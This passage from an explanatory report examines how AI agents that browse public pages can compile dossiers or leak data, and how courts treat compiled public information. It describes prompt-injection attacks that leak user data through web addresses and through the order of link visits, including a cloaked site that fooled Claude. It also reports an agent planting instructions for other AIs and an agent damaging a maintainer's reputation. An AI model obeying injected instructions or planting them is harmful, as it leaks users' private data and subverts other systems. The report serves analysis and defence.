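These tests may not predict how the furniture maker's research agent would behave, because the agents in them were told to attack something and it only has to compare prices. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where the filters would also be on. The matplotlib case is closer to everyday conditions, but the evidence about it is much worse. Together, the tests and the matplotlib case show that a capable agent with a difficult goal and an open connection may do far more than read, but they don't show how often this happens.

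### Instructions in public pages

Even an agent that only reads can cause harm if someone has written a page to make it do so. Anyone who runs a website, or can post a comment on one, can attempt prompt injection by including a sentence addressed to any agent that visits. The page remains public, and a human visitor may see nothing unusual.

Agents can be misled by such text, and they can also write it. In the AISI test, an agent tried to plant instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems would read them.

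An injected instruction can also make an agent leak data through the web address it requests, as in the earlier example of an email address in a server's logs. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an image or previews a link. Embrace The Red, a security blog whose author reported this weakness to OpenAI in 2023, calls it one of the most common in AI applications.

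OpenAI's rule of January 2026 is meant to stop such leaks. Under the rule, an agent automatically opens only addresses that a crawler has already recorded. An address that was on the web independently of a user's conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. An address that the agent has just assembled from someone's email would not be in the crawler's records.

OpenAI's use of public availability is narrower than the rule of thumb. It checks whether a web address is public to judge what a request might give away, not whether the page is safe to read. OpenAI promises only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It does not promise that browsing is safe in general, and it describes the check as one of several layers of protection.

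Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes the rule as a significant improvement. Embrace The Red had found ways around OpenAI's earlier protections, and some of OpenAI's apps had lacked them altogether. The new rule, too, will work only if every team at OpenAI applies it.

### How harmless requests carry a message

The remaining weakness is that the choice of a page can convey information even if its address contains none. Suppose a travel site has one page for each US state. Its owner normally learns nothing about a visitor from a request for the Ohio page. But if an agent is following a hidden instruction to open the page for its user's home state, the same request reveals where the user lives, even though the address is public, the crawler recorded it long ago, and the page may contain only hotel reviews.

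Several requests can reveal much more than one. If an attacker's site has 1,000 recorded pages, three visits in a particular order can distinguish a billion possibilities (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000), more than enough to give each of the 341.8 million people in the United States a different sequence. This is an upper limit, because the attacker still has to fool the agent and get it to follow the scheme correctly.

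OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its technical paper, according to the blog Embrace The Red. The blog suggests either blocking an agent from opening the same address twice in one session or making it reuse a saved copy. Either measure would make long messages harder to send, though short ones could still get through.

In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a real product had a similar weakness. Anthropic had given Claude a comparable rule, which let its tool for opening pages accept only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) explains that the rule had an exception that also let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened.

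The exception let a website's owner decide which addresses were available and what each one would mean. Paul built a site and used it to persuade Claude to follow a series of links, and the order of Claude's visits revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Each request on its own looked like ordinary browsing, since following links is how people normally read the web.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and closed the gap by preventing the tool from following links on the pages it opens. The fix also makes the tool less useful for honest users, because an agent that finds a useful reference on a page can now open it only if the search tool returns its address.

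OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules have the same problem as a permission check on individual facts. They approve each request separately, but the message is encoded in the sequence of requests. A system that tracked the whole sequence might detect an unusual pattern, but a person comparing hotels in several states also opens many similar pages in an order that reflects private preferences.

Paul's site showed the misleading text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Someone who checked the page in a logged-out browser could have opened it and would have seen nothing wrong. This also weakens the public-availability rule, because confirming that strangers can open a page doesn't confirm that they see what the agent sees.

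The leaked details came from Claude's memory of earlier conversations, so the user did not need to have connected an email account or a folder of documents. The original security argument holds only if an agent that reads the open web works without such memories, though many people would not think of them as access to private data.

A researcher demonstrated the leak, and there is no sign that criminals had used the gap against anyone. The leak was small, and Anthropic could fix it without cutting off Claude's access to the web. The fourth premise is false because reading a page can have side effects, but these side effects are easier to limit than an agent's ability to assemble a dossier from pages that contain no trap.

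## Case reports of harm from combined public information

In nearly all the well-documented cases of harm from combined public information, people combined the information without AI. These cases are still relevant to agents, which can do the same work with less effort. It is usually hard to establish whether combining the information made a difference, because someone who couldn't find an address online might have found it another way.

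### The attack on Judge Salas's family

On 19 July 2020, a man posing as a delivery driver went to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge. He killed her only child, 20-year-old Daniel Anderl, and seriously wounded her husband. *Assessing Daniel's Law* (Goldberg, 2023) reports that the attacker was Roy Den Hollander, a lawyer angry about one of her recent rulings.

*Statement of Judge Roslynn Mauskopf* (2021), by the then head of the federal courts' administrative office, reports that Den Hollander had found Salas's home address on the internet. He also knew which church the family attended and had "a complete dossier on me and my family", Salas said in a video quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge targeted in shooting by misogynistic lawyer calls for more protection* (2020). He had apparently compiled dossiers on more than a dozen people, including her. JURIST's *US federal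 judge targeted by gunman calls for better protection* (2020) reports that the FBI linked the attack to the killing of another lawyer in California eight days earlier.

The address alone was enough for him to find the house, and it isn't clear that he needed the rest of the dossier. The case is a better example of one dangerous fact than of many harmless facts becoming dangerous when combined. He might also have found the house without the internet. Mauskopf's list of murdered judges begins with John Wood in 1979, long before people-search websites existed.

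The second premise, that effort does not hold attackers back, is probably right about Den Hollander. A man prepared to kill on both sides of the country would have spent hours looking for an address, so an AI agent would have saved him little. But ABA Journal's *An attack on a judge's family is putting judicial security center stage* cites a threat specialist, Calhoun, who thinks that very few people with a grievance turn to violence, and that those who do are less likely to make a direct threat first. If there is often no warning, hiding a judge's address may be worthwhile even if it stops only some attackers. New Jersey and Congress both later passed laws to protect such addresses.

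### The Minnesota shootings

In June 2025, a gunman shot Minnesota state senator John Hoffman and his wife at their home, then killed state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband at theirs. Prosecutors said he had shouted "This is police" at the Hoffmans' door (Fortune, 2025). Authorities charged Vance Boelter with the attacks.

Notebooks that police found in Boelter's vehicle named more than 45 officials. Hortman's home address was next to her name, according to an FBI agent's affidavit cited by 404 Media. The notebooks also listed 11 people-search sites, Newstalk ZB reported. Gizmodo's *Alleged Minnesota Shooter Used Data Brokers to Find Lawmakers’ Addresses* reports that Boelter allegedly wrote "most property records in America are public".

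Accounts differ on what he did with the sites. The affidavit, as quoted by The Record, lists "identifying several websites" of this kind among his preparations. A specialist on data brokers told The Record that the evidence he had used them was overwhelming, but The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that it was unclear whether he had. In a commentary for the website Lawfare, Adler, Kadri and Sharma (2025) go further, writing that he had bought "murder-ready dossiers" with lawmakers' addresses and daily routines for less than the cost of a tank of petrol.

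The quoted part of the affidavit doesn't support that much. A list of sites suggests that he meant to search them, but it would take receipts or browsing records to prove that he did.

If Boelter did use the sites, he may not have needed them. Sherman points out that someone who searches paper records has to know roughly where a person lives and visit a government office, while a people-search site requires little more than a name. But a legislator's district already reveals the area. Even at ten minutes each, 45 searches would take only seven and a half hours, and the affidavit says Boelter planned the attacks extensively, so that much work would hardly have deterred him. The case is good evidence that a person accused of political murder took an interest in compiled data, but much weaker evidence that the victims would have been safe without it.

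### The screening of foreign students

In March 2025, US officials began investigating foreign students and academics who had joined protests about the war in Gaza. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and others sued the government. After a nine-day trial, the judge described how the investigations worked (Young, 2025, *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*).

Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website with profiles of more than 5,000 people whom it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Young did not determine whether the profiles were true. Other names came from the website of another group, Betar, and from senior officials. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security then searched for news articles and social media posts, and could also consult non-public sources.

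The usual team could not handle 5,000 names. Peter Hatch, the official in charge, testified that a small number of analysts would have needed six months, which his superiors would not have accepted. The department moved analysts from other work, including counterterrorism, to help. They wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the people, or about 250 at most. At the $16 per person that Paleka and colleagues measured, an agent could investigate all 5,000 for $80,000.

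The State Department reviewed the reports and decided what to do. Its officials privately acknowledged that some of the reports established little.

| Person | Public material in the analysts' report | What State Department officials noted |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud Khalil | News articles, social media posts, a Canary Mission article | Homeland Security had identified no other ground for deporting him, such as material support for terrorism |
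| Mohsen Mahdawi | News articles, social media posts | There was no indication of material support for terrorism |
| Badar Khan Suri | A website's reports, Instagram posts, his own articles | They had found no further open-source information about antisemitic conduct |
| Rümeysa Öztürk | A Canary Mission page, an opinion article she co-wrote, news about a student group | Homeland Security had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or support for terrorism |

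Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University, is the clearest example of harm from combining public information. Her article urged the university to sell its investments linked to Israel. The analysts attached a news report that Tufts had suspended a different group, Students for Justice in Palestine. Öztürk did not belong to that group, but her own organisation had backed some of the same proposals. Neither the article nor the news report incriminated her, but officials inferred from the two together that she had an "association" with a banned group.

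Agents arrested her four days after an official, John Armstrong, revoked her visa. Armstrong testified that her activities and associations had been key to his decision. Young believed him, but found no evidence that she had done anything beyond writing the article, criticising Israel and belonging to an organisation that also criticised Israel.

The harm spread to people who had not been arrested. Nadje Al-Ali, a Brown University professor with a green card, cancelled trips abroad, stopped going to protests and abandoned an article about Hamas and Israel.

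Officials could easily have found Khalil without a database, because he had been a spokesman for the protesters at Columbia University. They might never have noticed Öztürk without one. Canary Mission's page had already linked her name to her activism, and Hatch had not heard of Canary Mission before March 2025. But the list was harmful only because officials were willing to act on it. A 2021 memorandum told immigration officers never to treat the exercise of free speech rights as a factor in enforcement, and it was the policy in March 2024, the date of Öztürk's activism. Nobody can be sure that a public fact will stay harmless, because the people able to act on it may change.

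The government disputes most of this account. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in March 2025 that the removals were "not about free speech", because nobody has a right to a visa or a green card. He argued that the government would have turned away any applicant who had announced a plan to support Hamas and disrupt universities. In some cases, officials also cited reports of intimidation at protests. Armstrong testified that vetting mistakes can lead to terrorist attacks. The Harvard Crimson reported that government lawyers denied in court that there was a policy of deporting people for their opinions, and argued that the First Amendment does not fully apply to noncitizens.

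Young ruled in September 2025 that the policy existed and violated the First Amendment, and he set it aside in January 2026. He also ordered a measure to let members of the AAUP and another association quickly challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court has suspended it (Knight First Amendment Institute, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*). The institute represents the AAUP and its fellow plaintiffs, who want the appeals court to grant stronger relief. In their August brief, they also argue that immigration law does not bar the courts from hearing the case (AAUP, 2026). The government filed its latest brief on 29 October (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Government's Response and Reply*, 2026), and oral argument has not yet been scheduled. In a separate case in August, federal judge Noël Wise also found it unconstitutional to deport foreign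 students based on their speech (Spitalniak, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, 2026).

### Soldiers and ships on Strava

In late 2017, Strava, an app that records runs and bike rides, combined its users' activities into a world map that was brighter where more people had exercised. The map showed no names, but in January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that it revealed military bases. In parts of Syria and Afghanistan where few local people used the app, the bright lines followed the paths where foreign soldiers jogged.

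Removing names did not help, because the sensitive fact was about a place. No single run would have shown the layout of a base as clearly as the map did. But satellite pictures already showed many of the same bases, so the map mainly added information about the paths people used. No publicly known attack depended on it.

Later cases involved particular people. the5krunner's *Strava* (2026), a blogger's timeline, includes these:

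- In 2022, a trick using fake "segments", the stretches of route on which Strava ranks its users, exposed 100 people at Israeli bases, even those with private accounts.
- In 2024, the French newspaper *Le Monde* showed that bodyguards of the French, US and Russian presidents had revealed the leaders' movements through their own public profiles.
- In 2025, runs by French nuclear submarine crews revealed patrol schedules. The French Navy called this a problem but not a major risk.

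If a president's guard goes jogging from a certain hotel the day before a summit, the president will probably stay there too.

In the newest case, a sailor on the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* posted a seven-kilometre run to a public Strava profile on 13 March 2026, according to Task & Purpose. Gizmodo reported that *Le Monde* compared the run with satellite images taken about an hour later, which showed the ship roughly six kilometres away.

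President Macron had ordered the carrier to the Mediterranean ten days earlier, so its presence there was no secret, but its exact position was more sensitive. The Mediterranean covers about 2.5 million square kilometres, while a circle with a radius of six kilometres covers about 113. Without the sailor's run, someone with satellite images and no other clue to the ship's route would have had about 22,000 times as much sea to search. The position soon goes out of date, since a ship moving at 25 knots travels 46 kilometres in an hour. An attacker would have to see the run soon after the sailor posted it, which is easier with an agent that checks the profile continuously.

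Nobody has reported any harm to the carrier. The most serious harm associated with Strava is the killing of Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander, on one of his regular runs in Krasnodar in 2023. He had posted his routes publicly, so the killer could have used them to choose where to wait, but it is uncertain whether the killer did. Someone could also have learnt his routine by spending a few weeks watching the park where he ran. GIJN's *Running Into Open Secrets* notes that Rzhitsky was accused of a missile attack that killed 23 civilians in Ukraine, so people disagree about whether his death belongs on a list of harms.

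### A map of America's fibre networks

For his dissertation, George Mason University graduate student Sean Gorman mapped the fibre-optic cables that carry US internet traffic and the businesses and industries they connect. He got all his information from public websites, according to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*.

Gorman's complete map could show where many important customers depended on the same few cables, and so where an attack would do the most damage, whereas a single cable route reveals little about the network. *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (Blumenfeld, 2003) reports that Gorman's professor had called the work "tedious and unimportant", but after the attacks of September 2001, companies wanted to seize it and government officials wanted to suppress it. Some security experts wanted it burned or classified.

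Rappaport points out in *On the Map* that none of the information was classified. The executive order that now lets agencies classify compilations would not have covered an outsider's map.

The map is the purest example of aggregation among these cases, since nearly all of its value came from combining the pieces. But it illustrates a foreseen danger rather than actual harm, because no attack is known to have followed from Gorman's work. A map of a network's weak points can also help its owners as well as attackers, since it shows where to add a spare cable. Gorman, who received his doctorate in 2004, wrote his dissertation on protecting infrastructure.

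A government-funded study in 2004 gave some support to the view that public availability is a safe limit. It found that the great majority of federal websites with information about possible terrorist targets, such as airports and power plants, did not need censoring, because similar or better information was easily available elsewhere (Associated Press report in the Federation of American Scientists' news digest, 2004). This reasoning applies the public-availability rule to publishing. It is a good reason not to remove a particular page, but it doesn't show that a finished map combining public information would add nothing.

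### The false naming of Sunil Tripathi

In April 2013, two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, and the FBI released pictures of two suspects. Reddit users tried to identify them. Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, had been missing for a month, and his family had set up a Facebook page to find him.

A former classmate of Tripathi's wrote on Reddit that she thought she had seen him in surveillance footage, according to Salon's *Reddit apologizes for falsely accusing student of bombings* (2013). Users combined this with his disappearance and fragments they heard on police radio, and concluded that he was one of the bombers. The rumour then spread to Twitter.

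The identification was wrong, and the evidence for it was always weak, because many people resemble a blurred picture. If one young man in 10,000 looked enough like the suspect to fool an acquaintance, there would be about 1,500 such men among 15 million young American men. There was no good reason to think that a missing student was more likely than anyone else to be a bomber, so his disappearance did not narrow down the candidates, even though it seemed to.

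Hateful messages soon filled the Facebook page. Sunil Tripathi's family had hoped he might see the page and call home, but they took it down shortly after 10 p.m. that Thursday, WGBH (2013) reported. *Columbia Journalism Review* (2015) later wrote that Tripathi was already dead, so the accusation could harm only his family and friends. Poynter reported that his body was found in the water off a park in Providence, Rhode Island, on 23 April.

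Tripathi would not have been accused if Reddit users had not combined public information, because no page or broadcast had linked him to the bombing before they did. In this respect, the case is stronger evidence than the two shootings, where the attackers might have found the addresses anyway. Like the false claims in AI-written dossiers, it also counts against the argument from marginal risk.

Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, wrote that the activity had "started with noble intentions", according to NDTV. The users were volunteers trying to catch a murderer, so a rule aimed only at malicious people would not have stopped them.

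### Few documented cases with AI

There are few publicly reported cases in which an AI system combined public facts about a real person and serious harm followed. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer comes closest, but the damage was to his reputation. Journalists got current home addresses from Grok, but they were testing it and harmed nobody.

A 2026 Florida stalking case shows that a chatbot's involvement in a crime is not enough to make it a case of harm from combined public information. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He later pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *USA Today*. Colton (2026) also covered the plea in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty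 in Stalking Case*.

The man had dated the woman for six months and already knew where she spent her time, so he did not need a dossier on her. An officer who reviewed the logs said they contained only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Nothing reported about the case suggests that ChatGPT looked anything up for him. If anything, his use of ChatGPT helped protect her, because OpenAI's report led police to check that she was safe.

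The lack of cases is only weak evidence that AI has not contributed to such harm. Data brokers had been selling addresses online for decades when Boelter was arrested, yet experts told The Record that no earlier evidence had tied a broker so strongly to the murder of a public official. Agents that can compile a good dossier are much newer. Police found Boelter's notebook because it was in a car, whereas an agent's search leaves traces in an account that investigators may not think to check. OpenAI still rarely reports users to the police on its own initiative, so outsiders don't know most of what people ask chatbots about one another.

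### What case reports cannot show

These cases cannot show how common such harm is. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many people compile public information about others and how many of the people they research are harmed. Case reports record only some of the harm and leave out uneventful searches, which may happen every day as people look up old friends, tradesmen and prospective tenants.

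The reported cases also skew towards dramatic harm to prominent people. Reporters will cover the shooting of a legislator, but a tenant who loses a flat because of a compiled profile may never find out why. Cheap agents are most likely to affect people like that tenant. The cases could therefore exaggerate how often combining public information leads to violence, while missing most of the smaller harms.

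The case reports also lack a comparison group. Researchers can give one group of biologists a language model and another only the internet, but they can't rerun the events of June 2025 without people-search sites. They could come closer by comparing attacks on officials whose addresses had been removed with attacks on similar officials whose addresses were still online, but such attacks are so rare that finding a difference might take many years.

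Combining public information has also done much good. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, teaches reporters to use Strava, and *Le Monde*'s work on the carrier and the bodyguards made governments aware of weaknesses an enemy could have used. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relying heavily on videos of killings that had circulated on social media. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, the investigative group Bellingcat used public photographs and videos to trace the launcher to a Russian military unit.

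These investigators used much the same methods as the Reddit users. They compared faces, places and times in material that strangers had posted, and sometimes named individuals. But they usually had months to check a match, whereas the accusation against Tripathi spread within hours. Bellingcat also publishes its steps so that others can find mistakes.

There is no reliable count of the benefits either. Investigators publicise their successes, but their failures are less visible, and a search that reassures someone about a new landlord never becomes a case report. Nobody can therefore weigh the harms against the benefits to decide whether agents should be able to combine public pages. The cases are more useful for deciding which uses need attention. In these cases, finding a private home address, acting against people for what they had said and naming a suspect each caused trouble. Restricting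 any of these uses need not close the pages to a war crimes investigator.

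## How the law treats compiled public information

Courts and legislatures have often decided whether a collection of public facts deserves more protection than the same facts separately. They usually heard good arguments on both sides, so their decisions deserve some weight. But they seldom measured how much harm a compilation does, so their decisions are better evidence of what careful people consider reasonable than of how large the risk is.

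### A criminal record with public parts

In the late 1970s, a CBS journalist and a US press group, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, asked the FBI for the criminal records of four brothers named Medico. Their family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Reporters Committee's *Out of sight, out of bounds* recounts that the FBI released the records of the three brothers who had died but withheld those of Charles, who was still alive. The requesters sued in 1979, and the case reached the Supreme Court ten years later.

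An FBI "rap sheet" lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences. Most of the entries come from court or police records that are open to the public somewhere, so the requesters argued that a rap sheet could contain little that was still private. The Court disagreed, reasoning that if rap sheets were freely available, nobody would need to ask the FBI for them, and the government would not have had to spend money compiling them. It also pointed out that a computer can store for decades what people would otherwise forget.

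The US Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*, a bulletin for agencies that handle information requests, quotes the Court's conclusion that "a strong privacy interest inheres in the nondisclosure of compiled computerized information". The Court rejected the first two premises of the public-availability rule, at least for criminal records. It treated a compilation as different from the separate records because of the work needed to find them.

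The ruling interprets only the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must hand over. It doesn't stop anyone from visiting the courthouses and compiling the same list. All the justices agreed on the result, but two objected to a blanket rule for rap sheets. They said voters might have good reason to know, for example, that a candidate for Congress had recently been convicted of tax fraud.

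### Four weeks on public roads

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a journey on public roads, because anyone could have watched it. This is close to a rule that police may gather any information that is publicly available.

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to extend that reasoning to 28 days of GPS tracking, for two reasons. First, a stranger might see one journey, but the chance that anyone would see a whole month of them is practically zero. Second, the whole month reveals things that no single journey does. In the court's example, a visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a trip to a baby shop a few weeks later changes what an observer would conclude.

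The Supreme Court reviewed the same tracking in *United States v. Jones* (2012). The majority ruled against the police on the narrower ground that they had physically attached a device to the car, but five justices thought long-term tracking was a problem in itself. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Justice Sotomayor added that GPS tracking is cheap and secret, so it escapes ordinary restraints such as police budgets and public hostility.

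The Supreme Court acted on this concern in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, averaging 101 points a day. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven or more days of such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment and generally requires a warrant.

| Case | What the police obtained | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
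| *Knotts* (1983) | One car journey, by radio beeper | No |
| *Maynard* (2010) | 28 days of a car's movements, by GPS | Yes, because of what the whole reveals |
| *Jones* (2012) | The same 28 days | Yes, because police attached a device to the car |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | At least seven days of phone location records | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | A few hours of phone location records | Yes |

A case from Baltimore is even closer to the mosaic idea. In 2020, planes photographed most of the city every second during daylight. People appeared only as dots, but someone could often identify a person by following a dot to the house where that person spent every night. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021, by eight votes to seven, that police conducted a search when they used the pictures.

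These rulings restrain only governments, not private people who use agents. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* also involved phone and technology companies' records, which strangers could not look up. *Maynard* and *Jones* are better tests of the public-availability rule, because anyone may watch a car on a public road. Many of the judges in those cases did not accept that a month of movements was public merely because each journey was.

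### How much is too much

In *Jones*, Justice Alito wrote only that the police had surely crossed the line before the four-week mark. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, asked why four weeks was too long, and whether the answer would be the same for two days of tracking a suspected seller of stolen electronics or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist. Justice Kennedy made a similar complaint in *Carpenter*, where the majority did not explain why it chose seven days.

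The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that a court must decide not only how many days of surveillance are too many, but also which kinds of surveillance to add together and when to start counting again. If police collect six days of records in March and six more in June, a court could count twelve days or two separate periods of six. A developer would have the same trouble with an agent that reads three pages about someone every day for a month. Ninety pages might be too many, but it is hard to say when the agent should have stopped.

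This is a serious objection to using aggregation as a test, but not to the claim that aggregation matters. Laws often draw somewhat arbitrary lines, such as a voting age, when the extreme cases are clear but the ones in between are not. Bankston and Soltani try to draw such a line at a tenfold fall in cost. Software that has to permit or refuse each request would need a number, and no court has supplied one that would suit web pages.

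In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court avoided the problem for phone location records by dropping the minimum period. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained location records from Google. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in such records even when the police demand them "for only a limited time". A few hours of records can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

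A rule that protects certain kinds of information, in any amount, is much easier to apply than a limit on quantity. But it works only if someone knows in advance which kinds are sensitive, and the Netflix attack showed that even film ratings can be.

The ruling may also matter less in practice than a change to Google's product. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) notes that Google now keeps location histories on users' own devices and has told the Court it can no longer answer such demands.

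### Public data in American and European law

Privacy statutes deal more directly with private companies. California's main privacy law gives residents rights over personal information that businesses hold, such as the right to see and delete it. But ITIF explains that the law exempts "publicly available information" from most of its restrictions. The exemption covers government records and information that people have themselves made available to the general public. Other states have similar exemptions. A business that compiled a woman's property records and public social media posts could therefore fall largely outside these laws.

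The exemption does not necessarily cover what a business infers from those sources. California's attorney general advised in 2022 that a company must disclose its inferences about a consumer on request, even if it drew them from public records that it would not have to disclose. A federal privacy bill from the same year would have exempted inferences drawn entirely from multiple public sources, unless they revealed sensitive information. The bill never became law, but it shows that legislators can write a rule about combined information without restricting access to the sources.

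The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for public data. An organisation that collects personal data from open web pages needs a lawful basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. It must usually tell people that it has their data and where it got the data, and people can sometimes demand deletion. In 2022, the EU's highest court held that seemingly ordinary data can count as sensitive if they allow a reader to infer something sensitive. The case concerned a Lithuanian website that published the names of officials' partners, which could reveal an official's sexual orientation.

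A Finnish case resembles the rap sheet case. Anyone in Finland can look up other people's taxable income. In 2002, a Finnish company published the figures for 1.2 million people, and Finnish authorities later banned it from publishing them in bulk. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2017, with two of its 17 judges dissenting on that point. The court accepted that the data were open to the public, but it did not accept that a company could therefore publish them without limit.

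Suppose a recruiter's agent reads a job applicant's public posts and infers that she is depressed. In California, the posts might be exempt from the state's privacy law, but the applicant could probably ask to see the inference. In the EU, the recruiter would need a special justification for handling health information and would normally have to tell her about it. These rights don't help her much if she never learns that an agent investigated her. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activity, so it may not apply to a jealous boyfriend who does the same, although it can still apply to the company whose agent he uses.

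The UK has kept a version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a report with its early views on agents in January 2026. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, says the report is not formal guidance. The regulator warned that agents with open-ended goals may find or infer sensitive data their users never sought, and that organisations remain responsible when this happens. It advised organisations not to collect personal information just because it might be useful one day. It also suggested that users choose which tools and databases an agent can use, and that a person approve access to personal information. An agent that could open every public page by default would fit poorly with that advice.

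### Scraping and the case for open access

*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* concerned a company, hiQ, that copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions of which staff were likely to leave. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, partly because many members had switched off announcements of changes to their profiles. An employer might take such changes as a sign that a member was job-hunting.

A federal appeals court ruled for hiQ in its dispute with LinkedIn in 2022. It concluded that copying pages anyone can open without a password probably does not breach the main US law against computer hacking, and it saw little evidence that members who made their profiles public expected privacy. The ruling supports using public availability as the test for access, but it was preliminary and covered only part of the dispute. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms of use, and hiQ accepted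 a $500,000 judgment against it.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, argued for keeping such access open in a March 2026 paper. Its main proposal is to regulate harmful outputs instead of the data that go into AI systems. Developers would get legal protection if they respected websites' machine-readable opt-outs, filtered out sensitive personal information and disclosed what types of data they used for training. The Center argues that restrictions push AI development abroad, and notes that US organisations produced 40 notable AI models in 2025, compared with three in the EU. It concedes that data access is only one possible reason, and differences in investment and computing power could easily account for much of the gap.

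The proposal to focus on outputs seems sensible and resembles Surden's advice to restrict harmful conduct. However, the paper's example of a rule is a ban on disclosing "non-public personal information", and a dossier that combined a woman's public address with her public timetable might contain none. According to the same paper, agents could build detailed profiles from public and semi-private sources, so its output rule would need to cover combinations of information to address that risk.

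Opponents of open access argue that people cannot foresee how the information they publish will be combined, and that a remedy for a harmful output may come after someone has used it. The GDPR reflects that argument, but it also makes honest collection slower and legally uncertain, a burden that may fall hardest on small companies.

### Restricting records after an attack

Lawmakers have sometimes restricted access to a public source after someone used it to do harm. In 1989, an obsessed fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator obtained her address from California's motor vehicle records. Congress restricted the release of such records in 1994.

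Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in 2022, after the attack on Judge Salas's family. It bars data brokers from knowingly selling the home addresses and certain other details of federal judges and their close relatives. Judges can also demand that others take those details off the internet within 72 hours of receiving the request. The law has exceptions, including one for reporting on matters of public concern. The act would not have covered the state legislators in Minnesota.

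There is no good evidence yet that the law has prevented violence, which is so rare that a few years without an attack would not prove much. Some evidence suggests that determined people can still find judges' addresses. In 2025, many federal judges received unordered pizzas at home, some in the name of Salas's dead son. The senders evidently had the addresses, though it is not known whether they found them in sources the law covers.

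New Jersey's own law shows how such restrictions can hinder reporting. A local editor, Charles Kratovil, discovered that New Brunswick's police director was registered to vote in Cape May, about two hours' drive away. Kratovil obtained the exact address through a public records request, but the director invoked the law to stop him from publishing it. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled for the director in 2025. Kratovil could still report the town, which was most of the story, but he had to go to court to establish how much he could print.

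### Data that the government can buy

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police had made companies hand over records rather than buying them. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, US agencies therefore maintain that they need no warrant for commercially available information. In 2020, journalists reported that a military command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. A 2024 policy for intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data, but leaves each agency to decide which data qualify.

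This became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the ban on mass surveillance by warning that AI can assemble scattered data, including the detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations that the government can lawfully buy. He argued that such surveillance is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up". According to court records, Anthropic also feared that Claude, acting as an agent, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

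The department's chief technology officer said that existing law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans, so no further restriction was necessary. According to Just Security, the department does not count its bulk purchases of data as mass surveillance. The department also objected to a supplier deciding how the military could use a product. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations.

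Outside experts saw merit in both positions. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that the Pentagon's desire for full control within the law was reasonable, but that the lack of clear rules created distrust. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment thought that neither the Pentagon nor a company should write those rules.

Experiments such as those of Paleka and colleagues provide good evidence for Amodei's claim about capability, although they involved profiling volunteers one at a time, not searching a whole population. They can't show whether the government should be allowed to use that capability.

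OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War in late February. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Axios, the original terms mentioned only "private information", so they did not exclude data bought from brokers. An amendment announced on 2 March prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

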